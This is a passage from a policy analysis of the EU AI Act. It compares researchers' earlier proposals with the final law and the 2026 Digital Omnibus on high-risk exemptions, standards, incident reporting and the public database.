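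This is good evidence for the view that the legislature should decide on new areas. Eight months is not much longer than a delegated act could take, because the Commission must consult experts before adopting one, and Parliament and the Council then have up to six months to object.

But the circumstances were unusual. Parliament and the Council were already working on a bill to amend the Act and had to finish it before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. The images also have identifiable victims, many of them women and children, so it was easy to explain why the EU should act. The harms to society that the researchers described are spread thinly over many people and hard to prove. The ban does not show that the legislature would respond to those harms as quickly.

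### Companies that play down the role of AI

Clarke and colleagues also warned that companies might avoid the rules by presenting AI as a minor part of their decisions. In their example, a company uses an AI system to generate an insight, destroys the model and lets its staff apply what they have learned. A bank could do this by training a model on past loans to learn which customers tend to default, deleting the model, and giving its loan officers a checklist. The researchers thought the same requirements should apply in such a case, but admitted that it would be very hard to tell how far AI had been involved.

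The 2021 proposal had no general exemption for systems with a minor role, but Parliament and the Council each later added one. Under the Council's version, a listed system was not high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Parliament's version limited the high-risk category to systems that posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the authorities, which could object within three months.

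The final version is in Article 6(3). According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
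- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

This gives companies a stronger reason to understate what their AI does, because a smaller role can now exempt them from most of the duties. However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, finances or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers usually does this, so its provider cannot avoid the rules by saying that a manager makes the final decision.

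For other systems, the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, show this to the authorities on request, and register the system in the public EU database. If the authorities think the provider is wrong, they can investigate and make it comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. These rules are weaker than Parliament's version because the provider does not have to notify the authorities directly before selling the system.

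The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have abolished the duty to register these systems. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the entry. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. The authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists, researchers and campaign groups have lost the part of the entry that would have most helped them spot a doubtful claim.

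The European Commission also interprets the exemption in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement alone does not stop a system from being high-risk under the draft, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement can still support a claim that the system only does limited or preparatory work.

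None of this clearly covers the bank in the earlier example. Its staff assess customers using a checklist rather than an AI system. The bank could also argue that it built the model to study old loans and never intended it to evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. If so, there was no high-risk system to register or document, and the authorities might never find out that a model had produced the checklist.

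## Standards, testing, complaints and incident records

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are very general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no number or test. Technical standards and specifications fill in that detail, so whoever writes them has a lot of influence over how strict the law is in practice. The Cambridge researchers worried that the companies the law is meant to regulate would do most of the writing.

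### The health adviser and its fairness metric

Clarke and colleagues welcomed common specifications, because these make compliance easier to show and check. But they thought industry could "capture" the specifications. In their example, a company develops a digital health adviser and knows that its advice is less accurate for one demographic group. There is no agreed way to measure fairness in AI, so the company could argue for a metric that hides the problem.

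Suppose the adviser tells 20% of men and 20% of women to see a doctor, but identifies ill men much more accurately than ill women. Many sick women will then stay at home, and a metric that compares the two rates won't show the problem.

The researchers added that the company could manipulate its test data. If the adviser is right for 70 out of 100 women, its accuracy for women is 70%. If the company drops 25 of the 30 cases the adviser got wrong, the figure rises to 93%.

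As a remedy, the researchers wanted the AI Board to be involved in writing the specifications, and civil society groups to be able to attend meetings and submit proposals. But the example is hypothetical, and they did not cite a case in which companies had captured an AI standard.

There are also good reasons to let industry do much of the drafting. The engineers who build these systems know which tests are possible and what they cost, and a standard has to be workable to protect anyone. A campaign group might, for example, demand accuracy figures for every ethnic group from a company that does not know its users' ethnicity. (The Act does allow providers to process such sensitive data, under strict safeguards, if they need it to find and correct bias.) But technical expertise does not settle which fairness metric is best. For a diagnostic system, that depends partly on how much worse it is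 to miss an illness than to send a healthy person to the doctor, and patients can contribute at least as much to that judgement as engineers.

Opening the meetings might not make them balanced. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on the high-risk rules was open to everyone, and the 409 organisations that replied included 150 companies and 93 associations, but only 56 civil society groups and five consumer organisations. Drafting a standard takes much more time than answering a consultation, so groups with few staff would probably find it even harder to take part.

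### Who writes the standards under the Act

The Act relies mainly on harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write. Under Article 40, in the version that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose another method, but must then describe in detail how it complies. Providers of biometric systems have a further reason to follow the standards, because they can then assess their own systems instead of going to an outside body.

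Under Article 41, common specifications are a fallback that the Commission can adopt only if it has already asked for a standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, did not follow the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no published standard covering the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission must repeal a common specification when a standard replaces it. The researchers' advice about civil society therefore concerned common specifications, which are less important than standards, though they wanted the Board to have a role in both.

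The Act gives the Board that role, at least as an adviser. The Commission must consult it before requesting a standard, and the Board can give its opinion on existing standards without being asked.

Civil society has seats on a new advisory forum, along with industry, start-ups, smaller firms and academics. The Commission appoints the members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The permanent members include the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission must consult the forum when it prepares a request for standards or drafts common specifications.

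For harmonised standards, this consultation probably comes too early to prevent the problem in the researchers' example, because the request sets out what a standard should cover and the standards bodies choose the metrics later. At that later stage, Article 40 requires participants to "seek to" ensure a balanced representation of interests, but it sets no quotas.

The Act has other safeguards against a bad metric. The Commission must assess a standard before publishing its reference, and member states can challenge a defective standard. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Providers must document how accurate a high-risk system is for the specific groups it is meant for, and explain why their metrics are appropriate.

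If the health adviser is a medical device that an outside body has to check, that body can inspect the test data and run its own tests, which would make it much harder for the company to hide the missing cases. A provider of recruitment software assesses itself, so nobody else has to look at its test data before it sells the product.

### Late standards and postponed rules

The standards were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council gave this as one of the main reasons for using the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk rules, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

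The European Commission had proposed that the rules for Annex III uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know when the rules begin, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

The delay has a lasting effect because the high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that the provider can also go on selling new units of the same model. An AI health adviser that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

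The postponement shows that the process of drafting standards can affect when the law applies as well as how strict it is. It does not show that industry captured the standards, since the Omnibus does not attribute the delay to companies. The Commission could in principle have used common specifications in place of the delayed standards, but the Omnibus lists those specifications as late too.

### The wording of Article 15

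Clarke and colleagues also wanted more detail in the requirements themselves, partly to guide the people who would write the standards. They drafted three additions to Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:

- Providers could make a system more robust through "measures to ensure specification, assurance and alignment". Roughly, this means defining correctly what the system should do, being able to check and control what it does, and making it pursue the goals its designers intended.
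- Backup and fail-safe plans could include mechanisms that stop a system when its inputs or outputs leave a predefined "safe" range. A health adviser could refuse to recommend a dose above a set limit, for example.
- Defences against attack could include red-teaming, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws ("bug bounties"), secure hardware, threat modelling and adversarial testing.

None of this wording is in Article 15 of the Act. Its sentence on backup and fail-safe plans is unchanged from the 2021 proposal, which the researchers quoted. Article 14 does require that human overseers be able, where appropriate, to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but that depends on a person noticing the problem, while the researchers had an automatic mechanism in mind.

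Parliament and the Council expanded the passage on attacks, but they lengthened its list of threats rather than adding the list of methods the researchers had proposed. The 2021 text named data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act adds attacks on confidentiality and "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component. It also requires measures to detect and respond to attacks where appropriate, as well as to prevent them.

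The omission probably makes little difference to what providers must do. All three additions said that measures "may" help or "may" include something, so they would not have created any duties. Such lists are also arguably better kept out of a law, because methods go out of date and regulations are hard to amend. Standards can still require red-teaming, and examples would fit well in the guidelines that the Commission must publish on how to apply these requirements.

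Two of the researchers' terms appear in Annex XI, which covers documentation for general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the annex gives "red teaming" as an example of adversarial testing and lists "alignment and fine-tuning" among the changes that developers must describe. This is weak evidence of influence, since both terms were common in AI research.

### Complaints and whistle-blowers

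Clarke and colleagues next considered how authorities would find out about harm. They said that under the 2021 proposal, users were expected to report problems to the provider, who would pass them on. They wanted users to be able to take severe concerns directly to the authorities, and they wanted reporting channels for NGOs, unions, competing firms and whistle-blowers inside companies.

Article 85 of the Act largely provides this. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems. This is broader than what the researchers asked for in one respect, because the complaint does not have to be about something severe. But it must be about a suspected breach of the Act, so a person who thinks that a lawful chatbot is harming public debate cannot complain under this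 article. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate each one.

A company that builds on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission about the model's developer. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises, such as AI built into very large platforms.

Article 87 applies the EU's existing whistle-blower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of EU law. This also covers only infringements. An engineer who knew that a standard hid a flaw in the company's product, but that the product complied with the law, might not be protected.

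### Incident reports and what the 2026 review lacked

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The provider generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the definition doesn't mention harm to society. National authorities must immediately pass each report on to the Commission.

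For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. So the maker of the health adviser would not have to report a patient's death under Article 73, though it might have to report that the adviser discriminated against women. None of this reporting will begin before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

The researchers wanted the EU to turn such reports into an anonymised European database, so that companies could learn from each other's failures and the EU could see where the law needed changing. Article 73 does not require this, but the Commission will receive the reports anyway, so it could build the database without a new law.

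The 2026 review of the Act shows why better records would be useful. The European Commission relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the media. It listed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, and the Commission sorted them as follows:

- Almost half were outside the scope of the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.
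- About 10% probably fell under the rules for AI in products, and mostly involved medical devices or self-driving cars.
- Around 30% deserved closer analysis. Two thirds of these concerned prohibited or similar practices, and one third concerned the areas in Annex III.
- The rest were hypothetical risks or cases that the Act's transparency rules probably covered, such as unlabelled deepfakes.

That leaves roughly 380 incidents as evidence about the high-risk list. The Commission acknowledged that the data were incomplete and unverified, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. The summaries were often too short to show which rule applied, so the Commission mostly wrote of a "substantial" or "small" part instead of giving exact shares.

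The media also cover some kinds of harm more than others. A deepfake of a politician makes the news, but an AI health adviser that gives slightly worse advice to women may not, because no single patient can see the pattern. A database of providers' reports could help with such cases if the providers looked for the pattern themselves.

But the researchers' database would also have had a serious gap. They wanted to base it on reports the law already required, and the Act requires providers to report incidents only for high-risk systems. The database would therefore have contained little about uses missing from Annex III, the uses the Commission most needs to know about when deciding whether to extend the list. The Commission would still have needed media reports, complaints or research to find those uses. It plans to coordinate monitoring with the Board and national authorities before its next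 review.

### Expertise and funding for monitoring

Clarke and colleagues wanted some Board members to have expertise in monitoring and assessing AI and in spotting new risks early. The Act puts much of this expertise in a separate scientific panel. Its members must have up-to-date knowledge of AI, be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. The panel can warn the AI Office about risks from general-purpose models and helps national authorities on request. This may work better than giving experts seats on the Board, whose members represent governments. But the panel mainly deals with general-purpose models rather than looking for new high-risk uses.

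The researchers also asked the EU and member states to fund more work on monitoring and assessment, in government and in universities. The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, and the Omnibus adds a similar promise for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget. The Act also provides for testing centres that give authorities independent technical advice. These provisions support enforcement but commit no money to academic research.

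### The public database and Annex VIII

The researchers' last request concerned Annex VIII, which sets the contents of the EU's public database of high-risk systems. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that the Commission could update several other annexes but not this one, which they wrote "seems like an oversight". They expected new kinds of information to become important, such as a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), the computing power used to build it, or its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. They drafted a new paragraph for Article 60 that would have let the Commission add entries to the annex by delegated act.

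The Act does not include this power. Article 97 lists all the provisions under which the Commission can adopt delegated acts, and the article on the database is not among them. When the European Parliament and Council revised that list in the Omnibus, they added a power to update the new Annex XIV, but not Annex VIII. They did change Annex VIII themselves, deleting the summary of reasons for systems that providers consider exempt and the list of countries where such a system is on sale.

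An oversight could explain the gap in 2021, but it is a less likely explanation after two rounds of legislation. Parliament and the Council may prefer to decide for themselves what companies must make public, since some of this information is commercially sensitive.

Most of the technical details the researchers wanted are now in documents the public cannot see. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must record the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, and keep this record ready for the authorities. Annex XII requires them to tell companies that build on the model the number of parameters, but not the computing power. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document the computing power they used. Temperature does not appear in any of these annexes.

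This helps regulators, but the researchers also had users, academics and civil society in mind. For them, the most useful part of the database may be the instructions for use, which providers of most Annex III systems must upload. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. A job applicant or journalist could learn more about whether recruitment software is fair from those figures than from its number of parameters. The health adviser would not be in the database if it is high-risk only as a medical device, because the database covers Annex III uses.
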